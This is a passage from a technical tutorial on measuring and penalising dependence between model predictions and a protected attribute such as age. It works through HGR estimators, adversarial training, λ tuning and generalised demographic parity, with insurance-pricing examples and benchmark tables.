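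#### Choosing the degrees

Raising either degree cannot lower the estimate on a given sample, because the search can set the new coefficients to zero. In a thesis, Giuliani suggests raising the degrees until the estimate barely improves. On the Communities and Crime data, the HGR between the share of white residents and the rate of violent crime rose only from about 0.68 to 0.71 as the degrees went from 1 to 7. Giuliani and Lombardi consider a degree of around 3 the best compromise, but they used 5 in their experiments because a model trained against low-degree polynomials might shift its dependence into higher powers.

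This means an auditor has only two settings to report, whereas Giuliani and colleagues point out that reproducing a neural estimate requires the full network architecture and all the training settings. The coefficients are also easy to interpret. In one example, the coefficient was −3.24 on a² and −0.01 on a, which shows that the relationship is quadratic.

#### A faster version with one transformation

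If g is a straight line, requiring its variance to be 1 fixes its slope, and finding f is then an ordinary linear regression of age on powers of the price. Giuliani and Lombardi's fast version, HGR-SK, does this regression, then regresses price on powers of age, and returns the larger of the two correlations. Solving the regressions was almost a hundred times faster than running the optimiser.

For the U-shaped tariff, the first regression gives a correlation of 0, because drivers paying any given price are 50 years old on average. The second gives a correlation of 1, because the price is a quadratic function of age, so HGR-SK correctly gives 1. For the disc it gives 0, because the average price is the same at every age and the average age is the same at every price.

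The gap can be much wider. When g is linear, the search gives 0 if the average of S is the same at every price. In an example from Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, S is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prediction is arctan(S²) plus either 0 or π, chosen by a coin toss. The tangent function repeats every π, so the tangent of the prediction is always S², and HGR is 1. With g linear, the correlation is 0 when μ = 0 and between 0.63 and 0.89 when μ = σ. With f linear, it is at most 1/√5, or about 0.45, because the coin toss accounts for at least four fifths of the prediction's variance. At μ = 0, HGR-SK would therefore be at most 0.45, although HGR is 1.

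Real data may rarely look like this, but an insurer could produce something similar by quoting 20-year-olds either very low or very high prices and everyone else a mid-range price, with the same average price at every age.

#### Benchmarks

The thesis's comparison on artificial data, described earlier, covers 11 patterns at 16 noise levels, with about 1,000 points each and ten runs of each method per draw of the noise. HGR-KB with degree 5 came close to the best possible transformations on every pattern except y = sin(x²), where its degrees were probably too low. HGR-SK was the fastest but failed on the circle, for the same reason as on the disc. RDC gave results similar to those of HGR-KB and the networks in a tenth to a hundredth of the time.

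To isolate the effect of randomness in the estimators, Giuliani and Lombardi ran three of them with 30 random seeds. HGR-KB gave the same answer every time. RDC varied slightly, with a few larger jumps, and the neural estimates varied a lot. Giuliani and Lombardi argue that this variation may confuse decision-makers if the same model receives different fairness scores on different days. Averaging several runs would reduce the variation but take longer, and the neural method was already the slowest of those tested on samples from 11 to about a million points.

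A polynomial fit gives the same answer each time for the same drivers but a different answer for a new sample, so being deterministic does not make it accurate.

Giuliani and Lombardi also used the estimators as penalties. They trained networks to keep the HGR between the prediction and a protected attribute below a limit, and adjusted the penalty weight λ automatically. The networks predicted child poverty from census data, with income as the protected attribute; violent crime, with the share of white residents; and whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, with age. The table gives the HGR on held-out data and the training time in seconds.

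| Penalty | Child poverty, limit 0.4 | Violent crime, limit 0.3 | Income, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 s | 6 s | 15 s |
| HGR-KB | 0.36, 70 s | 0.37, 39 s | 0.19, 57 s |
| HGR-SK | 0.36, 38 s | 0.36, 12 s | 0.20, 22 s |
| Neural networks | 0.35, 88 s | 0.46, 60 s | 0.20, 73 s |

The penalties differed most clearly in training time, with HGR-SK adding 6 to 7 seconds and the networks 54 to 58. The networks continued from the previous step, so they needed only 50 rounds of training instead of 1,000. Starting afresh at each step would have widened the gap. Accuracy was similar for all three penalties.

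The HGR values can't be used to compare the methods' fairness, because each method measured its own result. An estimator that misses some dependence would give a low value for a model that still has it. Estimates from training data can also mislead. In the violent crime column, all three penalties met the limit of 0.3 on the training data but exceeded it on held-out data, the networks by the most. This was partly because the predictor itself overfit. Without a penalty, it explained all of the variation in the training data but only about half in the held-out data.

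Using HGR-KB as a penalty requires its gradient, which the optimiser does not provide. Giuliani and Lombardi hold the coefficients fixed at the values the optimiser finds and calculate how the correlation changes with the predictions. This gives the correct gradient as long as the best pair of transformations is unique, because at a maximum a small change in the coefficients has almost no effect on the correlation. HGR-SK does not need this step, since standard software can differentiate through a linear regression.

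### More than one pair

The estimators so far look only for the strongest pattern of dependence. Lee and colleagues (2020) extend the definition to k pairs of transformations and sum their k correlations. The transformations in each pair must be uncorrelated with those in the others. For the table of three age groups and three price levels, with singular values 0.8 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8 for one pair and 1.2 for two.

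It is hard to keep the pairs uncorrelated during gradient training, so Lee and colleagues use a relaxed version called Soft-HGR, which requires only that each function have mean 0:

maximise E[f(Ŷ)·g(S)] − ½ tr(cov(f) cov(g)).

Here f and g each produce k numbers, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up, cov is the covariance matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term stops the functions from growing without limit, so they don't need to be standardised. With one pair, the expression is cρ − ½c², where c is the product of the two standard deviations, and its maximum is ρ²/2, at c = ρ. With k pairs, the maximum is half the sum of the k largest squared correlations, or 0.40 for two pairs in the example. Soft-HGR therefore equals half of HGR² with one pair and rises to half of χ² when k is large enough to include every pattern.

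In their experiment with a continuous attribute, Lee and colleagues used networks with a single output for f and g, so they tested only one pair of transformations. Their method's modest advantage over the χ² penalty therefore cannot come from covering more patterns. Its advantage in speed was clearer. Soft-HGR, which needs no grid, took seconds per iteration, while the χ² penalty took just under a minute. Overall, they found their method about five times faster.

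A single network can also estimate χ² without any pairs. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, the network T takes a price and an age together, and the computer maximises

E[T(Ŷ, S)] − E[T(Ŷ, S′) + ¼ T(Ŷ, S′)²],

where S′ is the age of another driver drawn at random. The first average covers real drivers, and the second covers artificial ones whose price and age are independent. The best T at any point is 2(k − 1), where k is the ratio of the real density to the independent one, and substituting it gives exactly χ².

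A real network does not reach the best T, so the result is a lower bound on χ². This estimate may be below HGR², even though χ² was chosen because it is an upper bound on HGR². In a test on jointly Gaussian variables, the estimate stayed between HGR² and the true χ², but the 2020 version of the paper proposes only the estimator with two networks.

### Choosing an estimator

The formula h·k/(n − 1) gives a rough minimum sample size. The last column of the table gives the number of drivers needed to keep the average HGR of independent variables below 0.2 when the same drivers are used for both fitting and measuring. No such formula exists for neural networks, so their entry is based on the thesis, where they overfitted about 1,000 points.

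| Family | What it can miss | Randomness | Cost | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDC with ten frequencies | Sudden steps and very narrow patterns | Slight, from the random frequencies | 0.4 seconds for 100,000 points, but no gradient for training | Up to 10,000, fewer if the waves overlap |
| Two neural networks | Little in principle, but gradient ascent may not find the best pair | Large, from starting values and batches | Slowest in the benchmarks | Well over 1,000 |
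| Polynomials for f and g (HGR-KB) | Steps and repeated waves that need higher powers | None | Ten to a hundred times slower than RDC on 1,000 points | About 250 at degree 3, 650 at degree 5 |
| Polynomial for f or g only (HGR-SK) | Also any dependence that leaves both conditional averages flat | None | Fastest to train with | About 250 at degree 5 |
| Soft-HGR with k pairs | Patterns beyond the k strongest | As for neural networks | Grows with the sample, with no grid | As for neural networks, more as k rises |

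## Training a regression model with the penalty

With an estimator that responds smoothly to the predictions, an insurer can put HGR into the training loss. In the version that Grari and colleagues published in 2020, three neural networks train together. The predictor, h, turns a policy's features X into a quote. The other two are the networks f and g from the previous section, which together form the adversary. The objective is

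minimise over h, maximise over f and g: E[(h(X) − Y)²] + λ · E[f̂(h(X)) · ĝ(S)],

where the hats again mark standardised outputs. Since f and g appear only in the second term, training them raises the estimate of HGR. Training h lowers the prediction error plus λ times that estimate.

### One training step

Each step works on one mini-batch.

1. Draw b policies at random, each with its features, its driver's age and its cost.
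2. Compute a quote for each policy. Age is not an input to the predictor.
3. Feed the quotes to f and the ages to g, standardise both sets of outputs over the batch, and average their products. The result, J, is the current estimate of HGR.
4. Move the parameters of f and g one small step in the direction that raises J.
5. Move the parameters of h one small step in the direction that lowers the batch's mean squared error plus λ · J.

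The next batch starts from the updated f, g and h, so the adversary adapts to the predictor as it changes. Grari and colleagues ran a closely related algorithm on about 29,000 motor policies, and training took roughly 14,000 such steps and just under four minutes on a graphics card.

Step 5 changes a single quote ŷᵢ according to the gradient

2(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)/b + λ · f′(ŷᵢ) · (ĝᵢ − J · f̂ᵢ)/(b · σ),

where f′ is the slope of f and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs. The first part pulls the quote towards the true cost yᵢ. The batch of four drivers from the previous section shows what the second part does. There J was 0.71 and the output of f rose from 1 to 3 between quotes of 300 and 500 euros, a slope of 0.01 per euro. The costs below are new.

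| Driver | Age | Quote | Cost | Error part | Penalty part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 300 | 280 | 10 | −0.0018 λ |
| 2 | 45 | 300 | 320 | −10 | 0.0018 λ |
| 3 | 45 | 500 | 480 | 10 | −0.0018 λ |
| 4 | 65 | 500 | 520 | −10 | 0.0018 λ |

Gradient descent moves each quote against the sign of its gradient, so the penalty raises the 25-year-old's quote and lowers the 65-year-old's. It also pushes the quotes of the two 45-year-olds further apart, because a correlation falls when quotes vary more for reasons unrelated to age. Moving all four quotes by 10 euros in these directions cuts J from 0.71 to 0.63, and about half of that reduction comes from the change in the 45-year-olds' quotes. A penalty on HGR can therefore widen price differences between customers of the same age.

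In this batch the two parts cancel when λ is about 5,700, but that value depends on the currency unit (see the first section). Even with normalised outcomes, Grari and colleagues chose values of λ from 1.5 for motor claims to 20 for census data.

Other penalties change steps 3 and 4. With the neural χ² penalty in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, training takes one ascent step on the single network described in the previous section, then one descent step on the predictor with the same batch. A KDE-based χ² penalty needs no adversary, so the calculation on the density grid replaces step 3 and step 4 disappears.

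With polynomial transformations, the algorithm solves for the best coefficients on each batch instead of adjusting them gradually. Giuliani and Lombardi start each search from the previous training step's coefficients.

### The simulated household policy

The household insurance simulation from the first section shows what this training does to prices. Grari and colleagues generate each policy from these formulas:

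Age ~ N(40, 5)

Surface = 150 − 0.25 · (Age − 40)² + 5ε₁

Building age ~ N(30, 10)

Y = 100 + 0.0005 · exp(0.06 · Surface + 0.1 · Building age + 0.2ε₂)

N(40, 5) is a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 5, and ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal noise. Averaging over everything except the policyholder's age gives the expected cost at age a:

E[Y | Age = a] = 100 + 143 · exp(−0.015 · (a − 40)²).

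This is about 243 euros at age 40, 198 at 35 or 45, and 132 at 30 or 50. A network whose prices must not depend on the policyholder's age loses most of the information that floor area gives about cost, but it can still use the building's age freely.

Grari and colleagues trained networks at values of λ from 0 to 125, five times for each value. They trained on random samples of 70% of the policies and tested on the rest. The last column of the table gives the increase in MSE from the previous row per 0.01 reduction in HGR.

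| λ | HGR between price and age | MSE | Extra MSE per 0.01 of HGR removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1,229 | |
| 50 | 0.27 | 1,476 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1,861 | 28 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 1,938 | 10 |

### Choosing λ

Grari and colleagues suggest a λ between 25 and 50 for this case, beyond which each reduction in HGR sacrifices more predictive performance. That is reasonable advice for an insurer free to choose its own trade-off, but at λ = 50 the HGR is still 0.27. If a regulator set a limit of 0.10, λ = 125 would be the only setting in the table to meet it.

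The last column of the table is also odd. If the networks at λ = 50 and λ = 100 really minimised their losses, then switching to the λ = 100 network could not lower the loss at λ = 50, so its extra MSE must be at least 50 times the HGR it removes. By the same reasoning at λ = 100, the extra MSE must be at most 100 times the HGR removed. The last column should therefore lie between 0 and 0.5 in the second row, between 0.5 and 1 in the third, and between 1 and 1.25 in the fourth.

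The actual figures are many times larger, probably because the network trained on a rescaled loss. Rescaling cannot explain why the middle step reduces accuracy the most, but networks that stop short of the minimum or noise in the HGR estimates could.

An insurer willing to accept the error at λ = 100 should prefer λ = 125, which lowers HGR by another 0.08 and raises MSE by only 77. Training several networks at each λ and plotting every run is safer than trusting one smooth-looking curve. The choice of λ also needs held-out data separate from the data used for the final figures, because the best of many runs scores better on the data used to pick it than it would on new data.

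Giuliani and Lombardi avoid the search by fixing the acceptable dependence in advance. Their loss is

prediction loss + λ · max(0, HGR − τ),

where τ is the limit. The penalty vanishes whenever HGR is below τ, and training then improves accuracy alone. After each step an optimiser raises λ if HGR exceeds the limit. One run replaces a whole grid of them.

λ never decreases, because the excess over the limit is never negative. A few batches with inflated HGR estimates therefore leave it permanently higher than it needs to be. Giuliani and Lombardi find that models trained against the neural estimator are often slightly less accurate, which they attribute to the estimator's tendency to overestimate dependence.

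### Results on census, motor and crime data

Grari and colleagues also tested their method on three real data sets. They predicted child poverty in about 74,000 US census tracts, with the share of women as the protected attribute. They predicted average claim cost for 36,311 French motor insurance policies, with the driver's age as the protected attribute, and violent crime in 1,994 US communities, with one ethnic group's share of the population as the protected attribute.

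They compared their penalty with the KDE-based χ² penalty of Mary and colleagues and with a neural estimate of mutual information. They tuned λ for each method to give similar MSEs and averaged the held-out results over five runs. Each cell of the table gives the MSE followed by the neural estimate of HGR.

| Demographic parity | No penalty | Neural HGR | χ² | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
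| Census | 0.274 / 0.212 | 0.526 / 0.057 | 0.541 / 0.075 | 0.537 / 0.058 |
| Motor | 0.945 / 0.201 | 0.971 / 0.072 | 0.979 / 0.077 | 0.982 / 0.078 |
| Crime | 0.384 / 0.732 | 0.781 / 0.356 | 0.778 / 0.371 | 0.782 / 0.395 |

The penalty appears to remove about half of the motor insurance network's predictive power, although the MSE rises only from 0.945 to 0.971. The outcomes seem to have a variance of about 1 after normalisation, in which case a model that always predicts the average has an MSE of about 1. The motor network then explains 5.5% of the variation in claim costs without the penalty and 2.9% with it. By the same calculation, the census network loses about a third of its predictive power, and the crime network, whose MSE doubles from 0.384 to 0.781, loses about two thirds.

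The motor insurer may also have gained little from the penalty. Grari and colleagues report a second score, FairQuant, which is the average gap between the overall mean prediction and the mean prediction in each of 50 equal-sized age bands of the test data. The penalty reduced it from 0.008 to 0.006. Average prices hardly varied with age even without the penalty, so the HGR of 0.20 must have come from differences in the spread or shape of the prices, or from error in the estimate.

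The ranking of the three penalties is less certain than it looks in the table. The neural HGR penalty has the lowest HGR on every data set, but that score comes from the same kind of estimator it was trained against. FairQuant is a more neutral measure, and on it the neural penalty does clearly better on the census data (0.008, against 0.019 for χ² and 0.012 for mutual information) and the crime data (0.039, against 0.064 and 0.136). Grari and colleagues claim the best FairQuant on all three data sets, but on the motor data the neural penalty scored 0.006 and mutual information 0.004. The HGR values on the motor data differ by less than their spread between runs.

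The χ² penalty was less stable than the neural HGR penalty. Its MSE varied between runs by 0.119 on the motor data and 0.103 on the crime data, compared with 0.004 and 0.016 for neural HGR. Grari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating χ² with a KDE on the two smaller data sets. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, replacing the KDE with a neural network made the χ² penalty slightly better on the census and motor data but increased both MSE and HGR on the crime data.

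#### Equalised residuals

For equalised residuals, the same algorithm feeds the error Ŷ − Y to f instead of the quote.

| Equalised residuals | No penalty | Neural HGR | χ² | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.274 / 0.157 | 0.334 / 0.068 | 0.408 / 0.092 | 0.406 / 0.083 |
| Motor | 0.945 / 0.145 | 0.991 / 0.102 | 1.019 / 0.111 | 1.024 / 0.121 |
| Crime | 0.384 / 0.472 | 0.583 / 0.382 | 0.579 / 0.381 | 0.583 / 0.413 |

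On the census and crime data, this criterion raises prediction error much less than demographic parity does, as expected, because it lets predictions differ where outcomes differ. The neural HGR penalty has its clearest advantage on the census data, where it has both a lower error and a lower HGR than the other methods.

Every method performs poorly on the motor data. The MSEs are close to or above 1, so the models do about as well as a single price for everyone, and the HGR of the errors still falls only from 0.145 to between 0.10 and 0.12. This fits the earlier argument that penalising the HGR of the errors can favour a uniform price over an accurate one when most policies have no claim.

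In an earlier version of the household simulation, halving the HGR of the errors, from 0.61 to about 0.30, raised the MSE by 67% with the neural HGR penalty, 80% with neural χ² and 98% with KDE-based χ². Enforcing demographic parity to an HGR of about 0.05 raised the MSE by only 10%, compared with 58% calculated from the table above. The earlier simulation had one more input, the number of rooms. The increase in MSE from enforcing parity depends heavily on how much useful information remains once the model can no longer use anything related to age.

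### Results with polynomial penalties

Giuliani and Lombardi found similar results in their 2025 experiments. The previous section gave their HGR values and training times, and the table below shows how much accuracy each model kept on held-out data. The first two rows give the share of variance explained. The third gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

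| Outcome and protected attribute | Limit τ | No penalty | HGR-KB | HGR-SK | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child poverty, income | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Violent crime, share of white residents | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Earning over 50,000 dollars, age | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The choice of estimator hardly affects the results here, but they vary greatly by task. The extreme case is child poverty, where the model lost about 70% of its explanatory power under a seemingly lenient HGR limit of 0.4. If income completely determined child poverty, the outcome would be a function of income, and its correlation with the prediction could not exceed the HGR between prediction and income. The model could then explain at most 0.4², or 16%, of the variance. Income does not completely determine poverty, so the models can exceed this bound, and they explain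 about 20%.

Models trained with HGR-SK scored slightly higher on child poverty, but Giuliani and Lombardi found that these models showed slightly more dependence as measured by HGR-KB.

### How training fails

The penalty can remove only the dependence that the adversary detects. At the start of training, the adversary's networks, f and g, are close to random and J is near 0, so the predictor trains as if there were no penalty. If f and g stay under-trained, J stays low throughout and the finished model's prices still depend on age. A low J in the training log doesn't rule this out, because it comes from the same under-trained networks. To check, the modeller can freeze the predictor, train a new f and g from scratch until J stops rising, and compare the result with the logged value.

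A negative J in the log means that the predictor has changed faster than the adversary. The best pair of transformations never has a negative correlation, since reversing the sign of f would make it positive. Because the loss contains J and not its absolute value, the predictor can lower its loss by pushing J further below 0, which only makes prices depend on age in the opposite direction.

The usual remedy is to train the adversary more. The 2020 algorithm takes one ascent step for each descent step. In their 2022 paper on motor pricing, Grari and colleagues describe an adversary that takes several, and say that the more accurate adversary makes learning much more stable. The extra steps slow training. The modeller can also try a higher learning rate for f and g than for h.

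An older approach trains a single network to predict S from Ŷ and penalises the regression model when that network succeeds. Grari and colleagues prove that such a network finds the same dependence as HGR with g restricted to a straight line, so it misses the U-shaped tariff entirely, however long it is trained. On the census data, a well-known 2018 method of this kind ended with an MSE of 0.727 and an HGR of 0.097. The neural HGR penalty did better on both, with an MSE of 0.526 and an HGR of 0.057.

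Training can also fail by oscillating. Suppose the adversary detects a hump in prices at middle age. The predictor flattens the hump but lets prices drift upwards with age. The adversary then switches to detecting the drift, and the predictor, no longer penalised for the hump, brings it back. J and the MSE rise and fall without settling, so the final model depends on when training stops. A lower learning rate for the predictor helps, as does a penalty that covers several patterns at once, such as χ². The consistency proof for the neural estimator does not rule out oscillation, because it applies to a fixed set of predictions and the predictor changes at every step.

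Small batches show some dependence by chance. The previous section gave the range of HGR values this produces for polynomials of degree 5 in a batch of 200, and in a batch of 2,048 the range is still 0.05 to 0.11. A penalty that solves for the best transformations separately on each batch fits these chance patterns, and the predictor loses accuracy as training reduces them. Networks that learn the transformations with one small step per batch are less affected, because their parameters carry over between batches and chance patterns tend to average out.

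Large batches do not make up for a small data set. Grari and colleagues used 2,048 examples per batch on four data sets and 512 on the crime data, which has only about 1,600 training communities. Training f, g and h took 3,000 passes through these same communities. The HGR of about 0.36 that remained on held-out data may partly reflect a predictor that learned to lower the estimated dependence only in the training sample. It may also partly reflect estimation error, since each test set had only about 400 communities.

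Beyond some point, raising λ can increase the MSE without lowering HGR on new data. One reason is the floor set by batch noise. Another is that HGR ignores the size of price differences. If the quotes in the batch of four drivers were 399.50 and 400.50 euros instead of 300 and 500, J would still be 0.71, although the difference would be negligible. Shrinking all the quotes towards the average therefore doesn't reduce the penalty.

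Shrinking the spread of the predictions also makes training unstable. With the narrower quotes, a one-euro change would affect J 200 times as much as before, so an ordinary training step could overshoot badly. The modeller should lower λ if the spread collapses while J stays high, or if the MSE is close to the variance of the outcome.

### Penalising the prediction, a representation or the data

The penalty need not act on the prediction itself. A neural network computes its prediction in stages, and the list of numbers that it holds at an intermediate stage is a representation, Z. A modeller can penalise HGR(Z, S) instead, or change the data so that HGR(X, S) is small before any training begins. By the inequality given earlier with the properties of HGR,

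HGR(Ŷ, S) ≤ HGR(Z, S) ≤ HGR(X, S).

A low value at an early stage guarantees a low value later, but the requirement is stricter than demographic parity needs.

#### Representations

In the representation method of Grari and colleagues, an encoder network produces Z, a list of 64 numbers, and a second network, the head, turns Z into the prediction. The adversary's f takes Z as input. Each training step updates the head to reduce the prediction error alone, f and g to increase J, and the encoder to reduce the prediction error plus λJ.

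An artificial example illustrates the inequality. Without a penalty, the HGR with S was 0.52 for the representation and 0.30 for the prediction. With λ = 13, these values fell to 0.05 and 0.04, and accuracy fell from 79% to 68%.

On real data, the stricter requirement did not reduce accuracy more than the 2020 penalty on predictions did, although one would expect it to. The table compares the two methods on COMPAS, which records whether offenders reoffended, and Default, which records whether Taiwanese credit card holders failed to pay. Both datasets have age as the attribute and a yes-or-no outcome, so the table gives accuracy instead of MSE.

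| Data | Penalty on the prediction | Penalty on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Census | MSE 0.526, HGR 0.057 | MSE 0.523, HGR 0.054 |
| Motor | MSE 0.971, HGR 0.072 | MSE 0.962, HGR 0.070 |
| Crime | MSE 0.781, HGR 0.356 | MSE 0.783, HGR 0.369 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy 59.7%, HGR 0.147 | Accuracy 60.2%, HGR 0.063 |
| Default | Accuracy 79.9%, HGR 0.082 | Accuracy 80.8%, HGR 0.041 |

For regression the two penalties perform practically equally, and for classification the representation penalty roughly halves the HGR at similar accuracy. The representation penalty probably reduces accuracy little because the encoder learns Z for one task. Training does not reward the encoder for storing information about age that doesn't help predict the outcome, so the penalty removes little from Z that would have been harmless to keep.

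The stricter requirement is useful when several models share one representation, for example when an insurer uses it to predict claims, cancellations and fraud. The limit on HGR also applies to the predictions of any head, however steep or irregular its function.

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, pursue the same aim without HGR, which they consider too hard to estimate accurately when the attribute is continuous. Their measure compares the distribution of Z at each value of S with its overall distribution. It finds the largest difference between the two in the mean of any function from a chosen family, then averages these differences over S. They prove that a low value limits the generalised demographic parity score of any head built on Z.

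This guarantee is weaker than the one from HGR because it covers only average predictions and loosens as heads become steeper. For example, if functions in the chosen family change by at most 1 per unit of Z and a head can change by up to 100 per unit, the limit on the head's score is 100 times the measure. The advantage of this approach is that Kong and colleagues' estimator has a proven rate of convergence.

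#### Data

Cleaning the data is the strictest option, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, published in January 2026, argues that it removes too much. The argument applies the inequality above to any function of the data. Suppose an insurer's records include the customer's favourite radio station, which is closely related to age but irrelevant to claims. A prediction penalty can leave this variable alone because an accurate model barely uses it. A method that cleans the data must distort the variable until it no longer reveals age. If the method also limits how much each record can change, distorting this harmless variable uses up part of that limit.

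The paper's alternative still changes the data, but judges the change by the predictions that result. A transformation G alters the features and, optionally, the outcomes. A model h\* trains on the altered data, and G adjusts to minimise

prediction loss of h\* + λ · HGR(h\*(altered X), S),

subject to limits on how far G may move the features and outcomes. The tuning advice is to fix a fairly high λ and vary the limit on the features instead.

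People who receive the altered data may then train their own models. The proof that these models also become fairer assumes that h\* comes from a family of models large enough to contain them, and that both h\* and the recipient's model predict the altered outcomes well. In experiments with five kinds of model, the method generally had slightly better trade-offs than other ways of changing the data, but penalties applied during training did slightly better still. These experiments all used yes-or-no outcomes and protected attributes with two or four groups, so they provide little evidence about pricing by age.

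The reasons to change the data are therefore practical. It works when nobody can alter the training code of an existing system, and it lets an organisation that distributes data reduce discrimination in models it does not control. But the transformation takes S as an input, even for new records, so an insurer's new customers would have to state their age to get a quote. A penalty on the prediction or the representation avoids this.

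## Generalised demographic parity and other penalties on average predictions

An insurer that only wants to stop some ages from paying more on average can penalise variation in the conditional mean m(s) directly. It does not need the full independence that an HGR penalty enforces, and m(s) is easier to estimate because there are no transformations to search for.

### The GDP score

Jiang and colleagues measure how far m(s) is from flat with

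GDP = E[ |m(S) − E[Ŷ]| ].

Generalised demographic parity (GDP) has the same units as the prediction. For the U-shaped tariff, where prices run from 400 to 580 euros, GDP is 46 euros.

With two groups, GDP is proportional to the familiar gap between their averages. Let p be the share of customers in one group and d the gap. That group's average is (1 − p)·d away from the overall average, and the other group's is p·d away. Weighting each distance by the size of its group gives

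GDP = 2p(1 − p) · d.

In the earlier example, a fifth of the customers were young, and young drivers paid 600 euros while older drivers paid 300. GDP is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 300 = 96 euros. If young drivers made up only 1% of customers, the same gap would give a GDP of about 6 euros. GDP can therefore be low even when the gap is large, if the gap affects few people.

### Estimating GDP from data

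Jiang and colleagues propose two estimators. The histogram estimator cuts age into bands of equal width h and averages the predictions in each band. It then averages the distances of these band means from the overall mean, weighting each by the band's share of drivers. For the U-shaped tariff, ten-year bands give 44.4 euros, close to the true 46.2, but two bands that meet at 50 give 0.

The kernel estimator replaces the bands with a weighted average around each age:

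m̂(s) = Σ ŷₙ K((sₙ − s)/h) / Σ K((sₙ − s)/h).

K is a bump-shaped function, so with a bandwidth of a few years, a driver aged 41 counts almost fully towards the average at age 40 and a driver aged 60 hardly at all. The computer evaluates the curve of these averages at M ages and averages its distance from the overall mean, weighted by a kernel density estimate of the ages.

In both methods, a large h blurs m(s) and a small h leaves too few drivers in each average. For the histogram, the error from blurring is proportional to h, and chance adds a squared error proportional to 1/(Nh). Ignoring constants, the expected squared error is h² + 1/(Nh). It is smallest when h is proportional to N^(−1/3), which makes the squared error proportional to N^(−2/3).

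In the kernel average, the errors from drivers slightly younger and slightly older than s largely cancel. The smoothing bias is therefore of order h², and the squared error is of order h⁴ + 1/(Nh). If h shrinks like N^(−1/5), the squared error shrinks like N^(−4/5). Ten times as many drivers would divide the squared error by about 4.6 with bands and 6.3 with kernels.

Jiang and colleagues found the same ranking in simulations. They drew 1,000 points from jointly Gaussian variables, for which they could calculate GDP exactly. The kernel estimator had the smaller error at every mean and covariance they tried, and the histogram estimator's error was much more sensitive to the choice of h.

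The proofs assume that m(s) is smooth, and a surcharge that ends at age 25 breaks this assumption. Small samples also inflate GDP, as they inflate HGR, because chance differences between bands all count as positive distances. If prices have a standard deviation of 100 euros and do not depend on age, the average GDP with ten bands is about 17 euros for a batch of 200 drivers and about 0.8 euros for a portfolio of 100,000.

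GDP takes little computation. The number of operations is proportional to M·N, so with 50 grid points and a batch of 200, GDP needs about 10,000 operations, compared with 625,000 for the KDE estimate of HGR.

### A small HGR forces a small GDP

DPVar is the variance of m(S). The average distance of a variable from its mean never exceeds its standard deviation, so GDP is at most √DPVar.

The link to HGR comes from the conditional-expectation formula, with the roles of the two variables exchanged:

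HGR² = sup Var(E[f(Ŷ) | S]), over all f with mean 0 and variance 1.

One candidate for f is the standardised prediction itself, (Ŷ − E[Ŷ]) / sd(Ŷ). Its conditional average has variance DPVar / Var(Ŷ), which therefore cannot exceed HGR². Putting the two steps together gives

GDP ≤ √DPVar ≤ sd(Ŷ) · HGR.

If HGR is 0.1, GDP is at most 10 euros when prices have a standard deviation of 100 euros and at most 100 euros when the standard deviation is 1,000 euros.

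In the example with three age groups and two price levels, the average predictions in the groups are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and the overall average is 0.4. GDP is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.267. √DPVar is √0.08 = 0.283, which equals the standard deviation of the prediction (0.490) times HGR (0.577). The table adds two other cases from earlier sections.

| Case | GDP | √DPVar | sd(Ŷ) · HGR | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
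| Three age groups, two price levels | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.577 |
| U-shaped tariff | 46.2 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 1 |
| Points spread evenly over a disc | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

In the first two rows, √DPVar equals sd(Ŷ) · HGR because the best f is the prediction itself. For the disc, the best f squares the prediction, so HGR is positive even though the average prediction is the same at every value of the sensitive attribute.

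The ratio √DPVar / sd(Ŷ) is the highest correlation that any function of age can have with the untransformed price. HGR-SK, the fast polynomial estimator, already approximates this ratio when it regresses price on powers of age. An insurer can multiply the resulting correlation by the standard deviation of its prices to estimate √DPVar.

The inequality holds for the true HGR. An estimate that is too low, such as one from a heavily smoothed KDE, can give a bound that the model's GDP exceeds.

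### Where the two scores disagree

A GDP of zero does not constrain HGR. Suppose half of the customers have S = −1 and pay 9 or 11 euros, while the other half have S = +1 and pay 7 or 13 euros, with equal probability in each case. Both groups pay 10 euros on average, so GDP and DPVar are 0. But the price determines the customer's group, so HGR is 1.

GDP is useful if these predictions are premiums and the concern is how much each group pays in total. It is the wrong measure if they are risk scores and a lender rejects everyone above 12, because that rule rejects half of the customers with S = +1 and none of the others.

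Kong and colleagues generalise GDP to handle this case by replacing Ŷ with a function φ(Ŷ). If φ is 1 for scores above 12 and 0 otherwise, its averages in the two groups are 0 and 0.5, and GDP is 0.25. A modeller who knows the decision rule can apply GDP to the decision. HGR covers all possible rules, so it is safer when nobody knows how others will use the score.

Kong and colleagues make a similar point about representations. Two groups can have the same average representation but different average predictions, because a head can transform the representation. If the representation took the values 9 and 11 in one group and 7 and 13 in the other, both groups would average 10, but a head that squared the values would give average predictions of 101 and 109.

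GDP also depends on the scale of the prediction. The two groups have the same average price but different average log-prices, 2.298 and 2.255. An insurer that models log-prices should therefore convert them back to euros before computing GDP.

The opposite disagreement arises when the dependence is strong but the differences are tiny. Suppose the price is

Ŷ = 200 + 0.001 · S,

and ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80. HGR is 1, because the price determines the customer's age exactly. But prices run only from 200.02 to 200.08 euros, and GDP is 1.5 cents. For a price, GDP gives the sensible answer. If the same numbers were scores and a bank offered its best loans to the top tenth of applicants, however, every one of those loans would go to someone over 74.

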